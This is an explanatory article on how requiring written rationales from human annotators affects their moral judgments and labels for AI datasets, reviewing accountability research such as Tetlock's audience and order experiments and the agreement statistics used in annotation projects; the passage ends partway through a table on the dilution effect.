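# Requiring Written Justifications from Raters: How Accountability Changes Judgment and Moral Labels

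## What does it mean to ask a rater for a written justification?

A rater, or annotator, is a person who judges items so that the judgments can train or test an AI system. A label is the recorded judgment on one item, such as "wrong", "acceptable", or a score from 1 to 5. Some projects also require the rater to record a reason for each label, called a rationale or written justification. One would naturally expect raters to judge more carefully when they must give reasons.

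Psychologists have tested a similar supposition since the 1970s in research on accountability, the expectation of having to explain or justify one's judgment to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, summarizes 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. Accountability improves some judgments and worsens others, and Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the results as "an initially confusing patchwork quilt of findings". Whether any of these findings apply to raters depends on what raters do and on what a request for reasons adds to the job.

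### What labels are for

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (naming or categorizing what is there), evaluation (judging an item against a rubric or by preference) and production (making new data, such as captions). Asking a rater for a written justification adds a small production task to labelling or evaluation.

Developers use labels to train models in two main ways. A model can learn to reproduce the labels directly, as when a filter learns to flag hateful posts. Chatbots usually learn from labels less directly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. For each comparison, a rater read two answers to the same prompt, chose the better one, indicated how much better it was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Developers use such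 comparisons to train a reward model to score any answer, then adjust a language model until its answers score well.

Labels also serve as the answer key in tests of language models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three raters judge each of 500 short moral scenarios and counted how often language models matched the majority. The best models matched it on 88 to 89% of scenarios.

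An answer key is only as good as its answers, and here moral labels raise a difficulty that most others do not. If raters disagree about the species of a plant in a photograph, a botanist can settle the matter. Now consider an invented item:

> A dying patient's family asks the nurse in the morning whether he was in pain during the night. He was, but the nurse tells them that he slept peacefully. Is what the nurse did acceptable?

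Philosophers and clergy have opinions about this question, but no one has an answer key against which a project could score the raters. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat their majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". A project also can't count on a clear majority. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) drew 22,451 dilemmas and 684,360 replies from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conduct and strangers judge it and give reasons. Agreement on individual dilemmas ranged from unanimous to an even split.

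Two raters may disagree about the nurse for different reasons, and Harvey and colleagues distinguish five. One rater may have misread the item (error). The instructions may leave open whether "acceptable" means morally all right or permitted by the hospital's rules (ambiguity). The item may omit a fact that matters, such as whether the patient had begged the nurse to spare his family (impossibility). The raters may weigh honesty and kindness differently (subjectivity). Or one of them may not be the sort of judge the project wanted, having pasted in a chatbot's verdict (identity). A sentence of explanation could reveal some of these causes, which a label alone does not show. That would help whoever manages the project even if writing the sentence did nothing for the rater's judgment.

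### The forms a justification takes

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets that include explanations and sorted these into highlights (marked spans of text), free text, and "structured" explanations, which people write under constraints such as a fixed set of connecting phrases. Moral datasets often constrain raters further by offering a list of reasons to tick. The three forms that matter for moral labelling are therefore highlights, reasons chosen from a list, and free text.

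A span rationale consists of words in the item that the rater marks or copies. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) used this form for 3,000 tweets in *MFTCXplain*. Annotators assigned moral categories such as harm or betrayal, then highlighted the shortest stretches of text that supported each one. On the nurse item, a rater who answers "wrong" might mark "tells them that he slept peacefully". A rater who answers "acceptable" might mark the same words, since the comfort and the lie are in one clause, so the span shows which evidence a rater used but not the principle that led from it to the verdict.

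Some studies give raters a list of principles to choose from. Machidon and colleagues offered ten: harm, veracity, promissory fidelity (keeping promises), justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. A rater who condemns the nurse's lie would probably tick veracity and perhaps respectfulness. But raters in that part of the study gave reasons only for actions they judged wrong, so if a rater approved of the lie out of beneficence, that reason would not have been recorded. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) has raters score the relevance of each listed principle from 1 to 5, instead of simply ticking the ones that apply, and explain their choice. Either way, a list limits raters to reasons its designers thought of, and it may suggest reasons that played no part in the judgment.

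A free-text rationale is in the rater's own words, such as "If the family had known, they could have asked for better pain relief tonight." The item doesn't mention pain relief tonight, and no entry on the list quite captures it. Free text can bring in such considerations, but it is slow to write and hard to compare across raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced a general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications, which its authors believed was the first of its kind to be openly released.

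Wiegreffe and Marasović write that researchers collect this material for three purposes: as extra training data, as examples for models that must produce explanations, and as a standard for grading those explanations. All three take the label as given. The psychology of accountability bears on the separate question of whether requiring a reason changes the label.

### What the justification box combines

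Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Here the rater is the one answering, and may answer to a reviewer at the company that supplies raters, a researcher who will read the published dataset, or nobody. The rater may be answering for the verdict on the nurse or for the argument behind it. The consequences can be serious. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

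These facts matter only so far as the rater believes them. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, review work on "felt" accountability, which requires that a person expect a possible evaluation, think that an explanation might be necessary, have some audience in mind, and believe that rewards or penalties depend on the result. The person can feel accountable even if no evaluation ever takes place. A rater who writes a rationale in a text box is therefore not accountable if they are sure that nobody reads it. A rater who expects a phone call about the day's labels is accountable even without writing anything.

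Requiring a written justification usually changes several things at once. The rater may become identifiable, if the text carries a name or worker number, and may expect someone to evaluate the work. The rater also has to produce reasons, which is itself a mental task, and spends more time on the judgment, which allows for second thoughts. If labels differ when a justification is required, any of these four changes could be responsible.

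*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) shows how much it can matter whether people who must justify their ratings are identifiable. The study tested whether accountability would curb the common tendency to grade oneself generously. American undergraduates wrote a short essay and then graded it themselves. In one experiment, 150 students formed three equal groups. One group expected to defend their grades to a graduate student as identifiable individuals, another expected to defend them to the same reader in writing but anonymously, and the third did not expect to defend them. On an 11-point scale, the identifiable students gave themselves an average of 7.21, compared with 7.94 for the anonymous students and 8.27 for those who expected no accountability. The identifiable students' grades were significantly lower than those of either other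 group, but the difference between the other two groups was not statistically significant.

A follow-up with 115 students traced the effect of identifiability to the expectation of being evaluated. Some students learned that Becker was severe and would take notes on every sentence, while others learned that Becker was relaxed and would form no impression.

At face value, this means that an anonymous justification box does little, but the two groups differed in more than anonymity. Among students who answered the question, only 28 of 49 in the anonymous group believed that they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 in the identifiable group. The identifiable students also seem to have expected to explain their grades in conversation, while the anonymous students expected to write. Everyone graded first, so the experiment tested the effect of expecting to write reasons,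 not of writing them. Applying the result to a stranger's verdict on a nurse is also an inference, since the students were grading their own essays.

A cleaner test for raters would vary the components one at a time. One group could label the nurse item under their own names, with no justification box. Another could label it anonymously but know that a reviewer will check the label. A third could write out reasons and delete them before anyone reads them, and a fourth could simply wait forty seconds before the "submit" button works. Crossing all four factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, which is expensive. Comparing "box" with "no box" costs less and shows a project manager whether the whole package works, but not which part to keep.

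### How the request can vary

Two projects that both require justifications can put their raters in very different positions. Hall and colleagues single out two circumstances as especially important: whether the person knows the audience's preferences, and whether the demand comes before or after the person has decided. If the guidelines for the nurse item open with a page on the duty of honesty in medicine, the rater has a fair idea of what the reader wants to hear. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work shaped much of this field, proposed that people shift toward the audience's view when they know it, look for objections in advance when they don't, and collect reasons for their position when they have already committed to it.

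Timing also includes whether the rater fills in the label or the reason first, which is easy to confuse with when the rater learns that a reason is required. A rater may know about the requirement from the start and still fill in the label first because the form puts that field first. Another form may withhold the label field until the reason is complete. On a long job, the requirement can surprise a rater only on the first item, while the order of the fields applies to every item.

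Finally, the reader may evaluate the reasoning or the result. Under process accountability, raters answer for how they reached the verdict, such as whether they considered the family's interests as well as the patient's. Under outcome accountability, they answer for whether the verdict turned out to be right. It is unclear what that would mean for the nurse item, and in practice raters are usually judged by whether other raters gave the same label.

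### Agreement is not accuracy

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters raters, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge 100 moral items:

| | B: wrong | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: wrong** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
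| **A: acceptable** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Rater A answers "wrong" 60% of the time and rater B 50%. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer "wrong" on 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the items and both "acceptable" on 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

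κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance can change the result drastically. If each rater answered "wrong" on 90 of 100 items and they agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly below zero. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters, and weighted versions count large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones.

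Projects can also raise measured agreement by discarding judgments after collecting them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, but they kept only the three most similar judgments on each item and dropped items where even those three diverged widely. They credit the result to recruitment, quality control and this filtering. Every rater in the project wrote justifications, so we can't tell from the kappa whether justifications helped.

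Even an accurate kappa measures only whether raters agree with one another. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they share a mistaken assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. They can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Raters in the study by Machidon and colleagues gave matching labels 88.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. The principles they ticked on everyday moral scenarios had an average overlap of 0.420, measured as the number of principles both raters ticked divided by the number either ticked. If one rater cites veracity and respectfulness in condemning the nurse and another cites veracity and harm, their labels match but the overlap is one third. Raters have more room to differ when choosing several principles from ten than when choosing one label from two, so the figures are not directly comparable, but matching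 labels are still weak evidence that raters hold the same view.

If raters who must justify their labels in writing drift toward what they think is the project manager's opinion, agreement scores will rise, and the rise will look just like an improvement in quality. Trager and colleagues had their two Portuguese-language annotators discuss their disagreements, and the two then agreed more on both the labels and the marked spans. The researchers attribute this to cleared-up misunderstandings. That may well be right, but agreement would also have risen if one annotator had given way to the other.

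Test-retest consistency, how often a rater gives the same item the same label on a later occasion, helps with part of the problem. If two raters disagree about the nurse but each gives the same verdict a week later, the disagreement probably reflects their values, whereas if each changes their verdict, it is probably noise. Such changes are fairly common in similar tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Researchers seldom measure this consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who searched more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, and found 56 that reported measuring it.

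## How does knowing the audience's views change a rater's thinking?

In his social contingency model, a theory of how people cope with having to justify themselves, Tetlock proposed that people respond differently depending on whether they know their audience's views.

### The social contingency model

Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, proposed thinking of a person who makes a judgment as a kind of politician. They want the approval and respect of the people they answer to and, other things being equal, prefer to get them with as little effort as possible. The easiest way to do this depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

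Tetlock expects people to conform when they know the audience's views and have not yet committed to a position. They use what he calls the acceptability heuristic, adopting a position the audience will like instead of weighing the arguments. If the guidelines condemn lying to families, a rater can label the nurse's lie "wrong" without asking whether it left the family better off.

In an interview with Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that people sometimes shift toward their audience's views deliberately and sometimes without being aware of it. He also described "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their old opinions once the audience has gone. This return does little to help someone building a dataset, because the rater has already recorded the label by then.

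People who don't know the audience's views have nothing to conform to, so Tetlock expects them to engage in preemptive self-criticism, looking for objections to their own view before they settle on it. A rater who leans toward "acceptable" might imagine a reader who asks how the family can trust the hospital again, while one who leans toward "wrong" might imagine a reader who asks what good the truth would have done that morning. Neither rater knows which view the reader holds, so both have a reason to consider the other side.

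Once people have committed themselves, conforming and self-criticism become less attractive because changing one's mind now looks like weakness. Tetlock expects defensive bolstering, in which people put most of their effort into finding reasons they were right. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Raters whose pay depends on a reviewer's opinion are in a somewhat similar position, though a label on one item is a much smaller commitment than a corporate investment.

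People can also mix these strategies. Someone who doesn't know an audience's opinion might guess it, shift their own view toward that guess, and also think up counterarguments.

### The 1983 experiment

Tetlock tested the first two parts of the model in a 1983 article, *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*. Kunka (1985) described the design in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* and borrowed it for his own experiment.

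Participants gave their opinions on three social issues. Three of the four groups expected to explain and justify their answers to another participant, face to face. One of these groups learned that the partner was consistently liberal, another that the partner was consistently conservative, and the third learned nothing about the partner's views. The fourth group expected no discussion. Before answering the questionnaire, everyone wrote down their thoughts on each issue, and Tetlock assured them that the partner would not see these notes. The notes gave him a sample of what people had been thinking, separate from what they were willing to tell the partner.

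People who expected to discuss their views with a liberal gave more liberal answers than the group without a discussion, and people who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones, but their notes were no more complex. People who knew nothing about their partner wrote more complex notes than the other three groups. Their answers shifted slightly in the liberal direction, though not significantly, and Tetlock interpreted this shift as a guess at what the partner probably thought.

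The answers the partner would see changed considerably more than the private notes did. This suggests people were at least partly managing the impression they made, and had not completely changed their minds.

### Writing reasons before or after taking a position

In the 1983 experiment, everyone wrote down their thoughts before answering, so it could not show what happens after people commit themselves to an answer. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, repeated it with 325 participants and varied the order. Half of the conditions asked for thoughts before attitudes, and the other half reversed the order. Combining the two orders with four kinds of audience (none, unknown, liberal, conservative) made eight groups of about 40 people.

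The issues were affirmative action quotas, the introduction of tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Participants had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings. They also rated each policy on three 7-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The researchers averaged the three ratings and scored them so that higher numbers meant a more liberal attitude.

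The researchers told the unaccountable groups that nobody could trace their answers and that another institution would analyse them. The accountable groups signed their names and expected to justify their ratings in a tape-recorded conversation. The experiment varied the order of writing, but all of the accountable participants learned about the conversation before doing anything else.

Two coders scored the notes for integrative complexity, a measure of how many considerations a writer distinguishes and how far the writer connects them. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and no participant scored 7. One participant who called capital punishment barbaric, cited the commandment against killing and could not understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. Another thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent, and scored 3 for raising two considerations without connecting them.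 A third, who scored 5, compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals and concluded that execution was justified only when the crime was especially vicious and guilt was certain.

The same scale could be applied to rationales about the nurse. "Lying is wrong" would score 1. "Lying is wrong, but the truth would have hurt them" would probably score 3. A rationale that explained when the comfort outweighs the lie, for instance only if it was too late to do anything about the pain, might score 5. The score depends on how the reasons fit together, not on which verdict they support.

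Average results across the four issues were as follows:

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote their thoughts first, having an audience whose views they did not know raised the complexity of their notes from 1.56 to 2.05. The increase was statistically significant on three of the four issues. Complexity also rose on the fourth, tuition, but not significantly. People who knew the audience's views wrote significantly simpler notes than people who did not.

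When people gave their attitudes first, the effect of an unknown audience reversed, and complexity fell from 1.64 to 1.39. It also fell with the two known audiences. The order made no significant difference for unaccountable participants, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected that committing to a position would simplify people's thinking even if nobody was going to question them. People became more one-sided only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it.

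The order also affected what people wrote. Most participants were liberal, and those who gave their attitudes first listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 among those who wrote their thoughts first. The correlation between attitudes and liberal thoughts was 0.74 when attitudes came first and 0.60 when thoughts came first. Reasons that people wrote after stating their position fitted it better. A reviewer may well be impressed by how firmly such a rationale supports the label, even though the rater has left out whatever didn't fit.

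One result fits the model less well. The researchers also calculated the share of each person's thoughts that fell on their dominant side of the issue. Among people who wrote first, the share was 0.82 for those with no audience or a liberal one, 0.75 for those with an audience whose views were unknown, and 0.74 for those expecting a conservative. An audience with known views can evidently prompt people to consider both sides if most of them disagree with those views.

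### Why conformity depended on the order

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, attitudes shifted toward the audience's views, as predicted. The average attitude score was 5.49 for those expecting a liberal and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative, compared with 4.80 for those expecting nobody. Among people who gave their attitudes first, the three averages were 4.71, 4.67 and 4.64, which did not differ significantly.

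This surprised the researchers. If conformity is an effortless habit, as the term "acceptability heuristic" implies, people should not need five minutes of writing to do it. Beforehand, the researchers had also considered that people preparing for a conversation might try to imagine how the other person thinks. This would bring that person's arguments to mind, and people would then consider those arguments when forming their own views.

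The private notes support this second explanation. People expecting a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, while people expecting a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93. Participants had no obvious reason to slant notes that the researchers had promised to keep confidential. When the researchers adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts, the effect of the audience on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. So people seem to have partly persuaded themselves and partly told the audience what it wanted to hear.

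The evidence for self-persuasion is inconclusive. The adjustment relies on correlations, and someone who had already decided to please a liberal partner might have used the notes to rehearse liberal arguments. Also, no group spent five minutes thinking about the partner without writing, so the time to think may have mattered more than the writing.

If raters do persuade themselves that the project manager is right, the resulting labels will be hard to detect. Raters who only pretend to agree might change their labels on an anonymous retest, but those who have come to agree could give the same labels both times, making test-retest consistency look excellent.

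### Should a form ask for the reason or the label first?

Tetlock and colleagues studied political opinions, so any advice about labelling forms is an inference from their results. Asking raters for a reason first should lead them to consider more before they choose a label if they don't know what the reader thinks, but it gives them a chance to talk themselves into the reader's view if they do.

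Asking for the label first seems to have the opposite advantages and drawbacks. In the 1989 experiment, it kept the audience's views from influencing people's stated attitudes, but made their reasons simpler. A project that has already revealed its view of lying but wants raters' own verdicts on the nurse might therefore do better to collect the label first. It should then treat the rationales as arguments for the label, not as a record of how the rater reached it.

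The order of the fields also only roughly matches the order in which raters think. Many raters will have decided about the nurse by the end of the second sentence, and if the reason field comes first, they may use it to defend a label they have not yet clicked. If the label comes first, raters are only weakly committed to it while they can still change it. A form that shows both fields on one page, with a single "submit" button at the bottom, may not produce either condition in the experiment.

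A larger difference is that participants in both experiments wrote their thoughts privately and expected to defend their attitude ratings, not those notes, in a later conversation. A rater's rationale is usually written for others to read. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish changes in what people say they think from changes in how they think. Private notes offer some evidence of changes in how people think, but a rationale written for a reviewer can reflect both kinds of change. A rater who writes "however, honesty also matters" may have considered honesty, or may have added the phrase because reviewers like to see qualifications.

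Participants in the 1989 study considered four issues and expected one conversation, whereas a rater may label hundreds of scenarios and receive feedback along the way. If the reviewer sends back three labels that excuse a lie and none that condemn one, the rater can infer the reviewer's views. Any benefit of not knowing the audience's views could therefore wear off during a job, and it would be worth comparing the first day's labels with the last day's.

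### When does accountability lead to open-minded thinking?

In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock list the conditions under which they expect people to think hard and self-critically. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. They must also believe that the audience is interested in accuracy, cares more about how they reached the judgment than about the judgment itself, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

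These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." It is worth checking whether an ordinary annotation project meets them.

In an experiment by Tetlock with evidence from a murder trial, accountability made people less attached to their first impressions, but only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. A project can easily meet this condition by telling raters about the justification requirement before they start. On a long labelling job, raters will know about it after the first item anyway.

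Keeping the audience's views unknown is much harder, because raters learn what the project wants from its guidelines, and worked examples usually include a verdict. If the guidelines don't define "acceptable", raters will interpret it differently, which is the ambiguity Harvey and colleagues warn about. A possible compromise is to define the term without applying it to a disputed case. The guidelines could define "acceptable" as morally permissible regardless of hospital rules, and illustrate this with an example on which nearly everyone agrees. Tetlock mentions a comparable proposal for government, Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which officials from different parts of an organisation argue opposing positions before a leader whose view they do not know.

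Raters who aren't told their readers' views can still guess them. They may assume that a technology company prefers cautious answers, or that academics prefer liberal ones, and conform to that guess. If the readers disagree among themselves, telling raters so might discourage this better than saying nothing.

In many projects, raters have reason to doubt that the reader is interested in accuracy and reasoning. A rater who loses pay for disagreeing with other raters will reasonably conclude that the reader wants matching labels. Raters may also doubt that the reader is well informed. If they suspect that a reviewer spends three seconds on each rationale, they have little reason to anticipate a clever objection.

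Finally, raters must accept that the reader is entitled to ask for their reasons. Beck quotes a review in which Tetlock warns that people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more strongly or disengage from the task. An employer can usually ask for reasons without causing offence, but a rater might resent having to defend a sincere moral or religious conviction to an anonymous contractor, and a bored rater might paste the same justification into every box.

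Raters may also have more than one audience, such as the company that pays them and the client that ordered the labels. Green, Visser and Tetlock studied people under such cross-pressures in a 2000 paper. Its subtitle contrasts "low-effort evasive tactics and high-effort quests for complex compromises". On the nurse item, an evasive rater would choose the middle of the scale, if there is one, and write that it depends.

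### How well does the model hold up?

Accountability to an audience with unknown views raised complexity by half a point on a 7-point scale. The highest group average was 2.05, halfway between a text with one consideration and a text with two that the writer leaves unconnected, so even that group's notes were mostly quite simple. The gain was still large relative to how much people differed from one another. The reported test statistic (F = 15.51, with about 41 people in each group) corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

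The scoring itself seems sound. The two coders' scores correlated at 0.87. One coder knew the hypotheses, but the researchers settled every disagreement in favour of the other coder, so this knowledge could not have influenced the final scores.

It is less clear that higher complexity is better. A person can see many sides of a question and still get it wrong. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people let irrelevant details weaken their predictions, which is called the dilution effect. When a moral item has no answer key, nobody can check whether the more complex rationale accompanies the better label. A rationale such as "He lied to people who trusted him" would get a low complexity score, but it might be a sufficient explanation for some lies.

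The participants also came from a mostly liberal pool and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that this liberal atmosphere made people less willing to move toward a conservative audience, which had a smaller effect (0.43 points) than a liberal one (0.69 points). They found few effects of individual differences, but socially anxious people responded more strongly in two of the groups. These people wrote more complex notes when they didn't know the audience's views and listed their thoughts before giving their attitudes. They wrote simpler notes when the audience was conservative and they gave their attitudes first. The same justification form may therefore affect two raters differently.

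Conformity also appears outside the student laboratory. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Their professional experience evidently did not prevent this, so hiring experts as raters may not avoid the problem.

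The evidence for the claim about unknown audiences is weaker. For an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know, while others were assured of anonymity. Accountability had no significant effect on integrative complexity (p = 0.324). A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed a true effect as large as the one reported in 1989.

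But significantly more students dropped out of the accountable group (p = 0.007), so the students who remained in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale) and less comfortable, although they also enjoyed themselves more. If the students who left Ploger's study were the nervous ones, and would have reacted most strongly to the audience, their departure would have hidden part of the effect. This is speculation, but dropout is also a practical concern. A project that requires justifications on abortion or euthanasia may lose the raters who least like to argue, and its labels could change because different people are giving them.

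Kunka's experiment tested only known audiences. Participants judging moral dilemmas moved toward the middle whichever side they expected to face, and the complexity of their thinking did not change significantly. The result for complexity fits Tetlock's model, but the movement toward the middle does not, because Tetlock would expect people to move toward the audience's views.

The idea of defensive bolstering grew partly out of research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their conduct and beliefs conflict. One standard method, induced compliance, gets people to argue against their own opinion and tests whether they come to believe what they argued. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce this effect. That failure weakens the idea that people bolster a position merely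 to relieve their own discomfort. It is less of a problem for the idea that they bolster it for an audience, because in a 1989 study, people who expected no audience did not simplify their thinking after committing themselves.

Recent evidence also suggests that people who work online do not always do what a requester seems to want. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports preregistered experiments with 2,254 participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. The tasks were a game about dividing money, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Participants who were told the researchers' hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, but there was no evidence that they changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes to match. Raters who can guess a project's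 preferences may therefore conform less than the experiments on accountability suggest. But a researcher's hypothesis is only a prediction about how people will answer, and it exerts less pressure than the moral opinion of a reviewer who will read the rater's reasons and can reject the work.

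## Which errors does accountability reduce, and which does it increase?

Psychologists have tested whether accountability makes judgments better as well as more complex by studying systematic errors, which are mistakes that most people make in the same direction. None of these experiments asked for moral judgments, so applying the results to raters is an inference.

### Errors that accountability reduces

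In a primacy effect, the facts people learn first influence their conclusion more than equally strong facts they learn later. Tetlock (1983) tested whether accountability prevents this by having 72 students act as jurors in a murder case (described in Schillemans, 2022, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*). Students who had nobody to answer to relied mostly on their first impressions. Accountability prevented this only when students knew about it before they read the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger report that it also improved recall.

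The timing of the request for reasons presumably matters because people interpret evidence as they read it. A juror who already suspects Grey may find a good alibi suspiciously neat, and asking for reasons at the end is too late to change how the juror read it.

Timing mattered in the same way for overconfidence. People are overconfident when they are right less often than they expect, such as when only 70% of the answers they call "90% certain" are correct. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants a stranger's answers to 16 personality questionnaire items and had them predict the stranger's answers to 16 more. Some participants made their predictions anonymously. Others learned that they would have to justify their predictions, either before or after they saw the stranger's answers. Those who learned beforehand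 formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them than either of the other groups. This is some of the best evidence that accountability can improve judgment, because the researchers could check every prediction against a real person's answers.

Overattribution means explaining someone's behaviour by their character or beliefs while neglecting the pressure they were under. In the usual test, people read an essay knowing that the writer was assigned a side to argue, yet they still tend to conclude that the writer agrees with the essay. Tetlock found in 1985 that accountability reduced this error too.

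Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, found that the benefit depends on how good the evidence looks. In one of their studies, 80 Belgian students learned that someone had been required to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines. They never saw the essay, and the instructions invited them to circle the midpoint of the scale if they could not judge the author's real opinion. The researchers also described the study the essay was written for. This background contained no information about the author, but for some students it seemed to fit the topic, as when a personality study had asked for an essay on euthanasia. Only 10% of the unaccountable students who received a fitting background declined to judge, compared with 50 to 60% of accountable students.

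In another study, 40 students read an essay against euthanasia. Half believed it came from a psychology seminar and searched it for defence mechanisms, such as denial. The others believed it came from a linguistics seminar and searched the same text for figures of speech. They then estimated the writer's attitude on a scale from 1 (completely against euthanasia) to 9 (not at all against it). In the linguistics version, accountable students' estimates averaged 3.9 and unaccountable students' 2.7, so accountability made students less willing to infer the writer's beliefs from the essay. In the psychology version, the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, which did not differ significantly. The writer had equally little choice of position in both versions, but accountable students apparently felt entitled to use the essay when its defence mechanisms looked like good evidence about the writer.

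Besides the experiments on identifiability, Sedikides and colleagues ran two simpler ones on self-enhancement, or judging oneself too favourably. In the first, 77 students graded their own essays on a 9-point scale. Those who expected to defend their grades to a graduate student gave themselves an average of 6.31, compared with 6.82 for the others. The difference was much larger in the second experiment, where 82 students used an 11-point scale and accountable students averaged 7.71, compared with 9.43 for the others. Half of the 82 were told the reader was a prizewinning doctoral student, and half were told it was a high school student. Students graded themselves more strictly when the reader was the doctoral student, but accountability lowered grades by a similar amount with either reader. If this carries over to labelling, a reviewer need not be an expert to influence raters.

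It is less certain that the stricter grades were more accurate. The researchers compared the accountable students' grades with those of unaccountable students, not with an independent marker's, so some of the accountable students may have been too modest.

Caution could explain several of these findings. If people tend to be overconfident, too generous to themselves and too quick to judge a stranger's beliefs, becoming more cautious will improve their answers even if they don't think harder. Caution does not explain why accountable people remembered more evidence or predicted questionnaire answers more accurately. But a stronger test of whether accountability makes people think harder would need a task in which the moderate answer is wrong.

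### How irrelevant details weaken a prediction

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that irrelevant details make people's predictions less extreme, which is called the dilution effect. Most people who know only that a student studies 31 hours a week predict that he gets high grades. If they also learn that he is cheerful and sometimes plays tennis, they predict grades closer to the average. Tetlock and Boettger expected accountability to make this effect worse, because people who try to take everything into account will also use irrelevant details.

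In one experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. Some participants received only relevant facts. Others also received irrelevant details, facts that pointed the opposite way, or further facts that pointed the same way. Half of each group expected to discuss their impressions in a tape-recorded interview, and the other half believed that nobody could trace their answers. The original evidence was either favourable or unfavourable, which made 16 conditions with ten people in each.

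To make sure the irrelevant details were irrelevant, the researchers used only those that at least 80% of a separate group of students considered useless for the prediction. Other students confirmed that the details were still useless in combination and did not suggest an average person. The researchers also told participants that they might not find the information useful, and that anyone with no useful information should predict an average grade, about 3.0, for Robert and tick the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David.

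Participants wrote down their thoughts for five minutes and then made each prediction. Whether the evidence was favourable or unfavourable made no difference to how far predictions lay from the average, so the researchers combined the two, which left 20 people in each group. The average distances were:

| Information | Robert, unaccountable | Robert, accountable | David, unaccountable | David, accountable |
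|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
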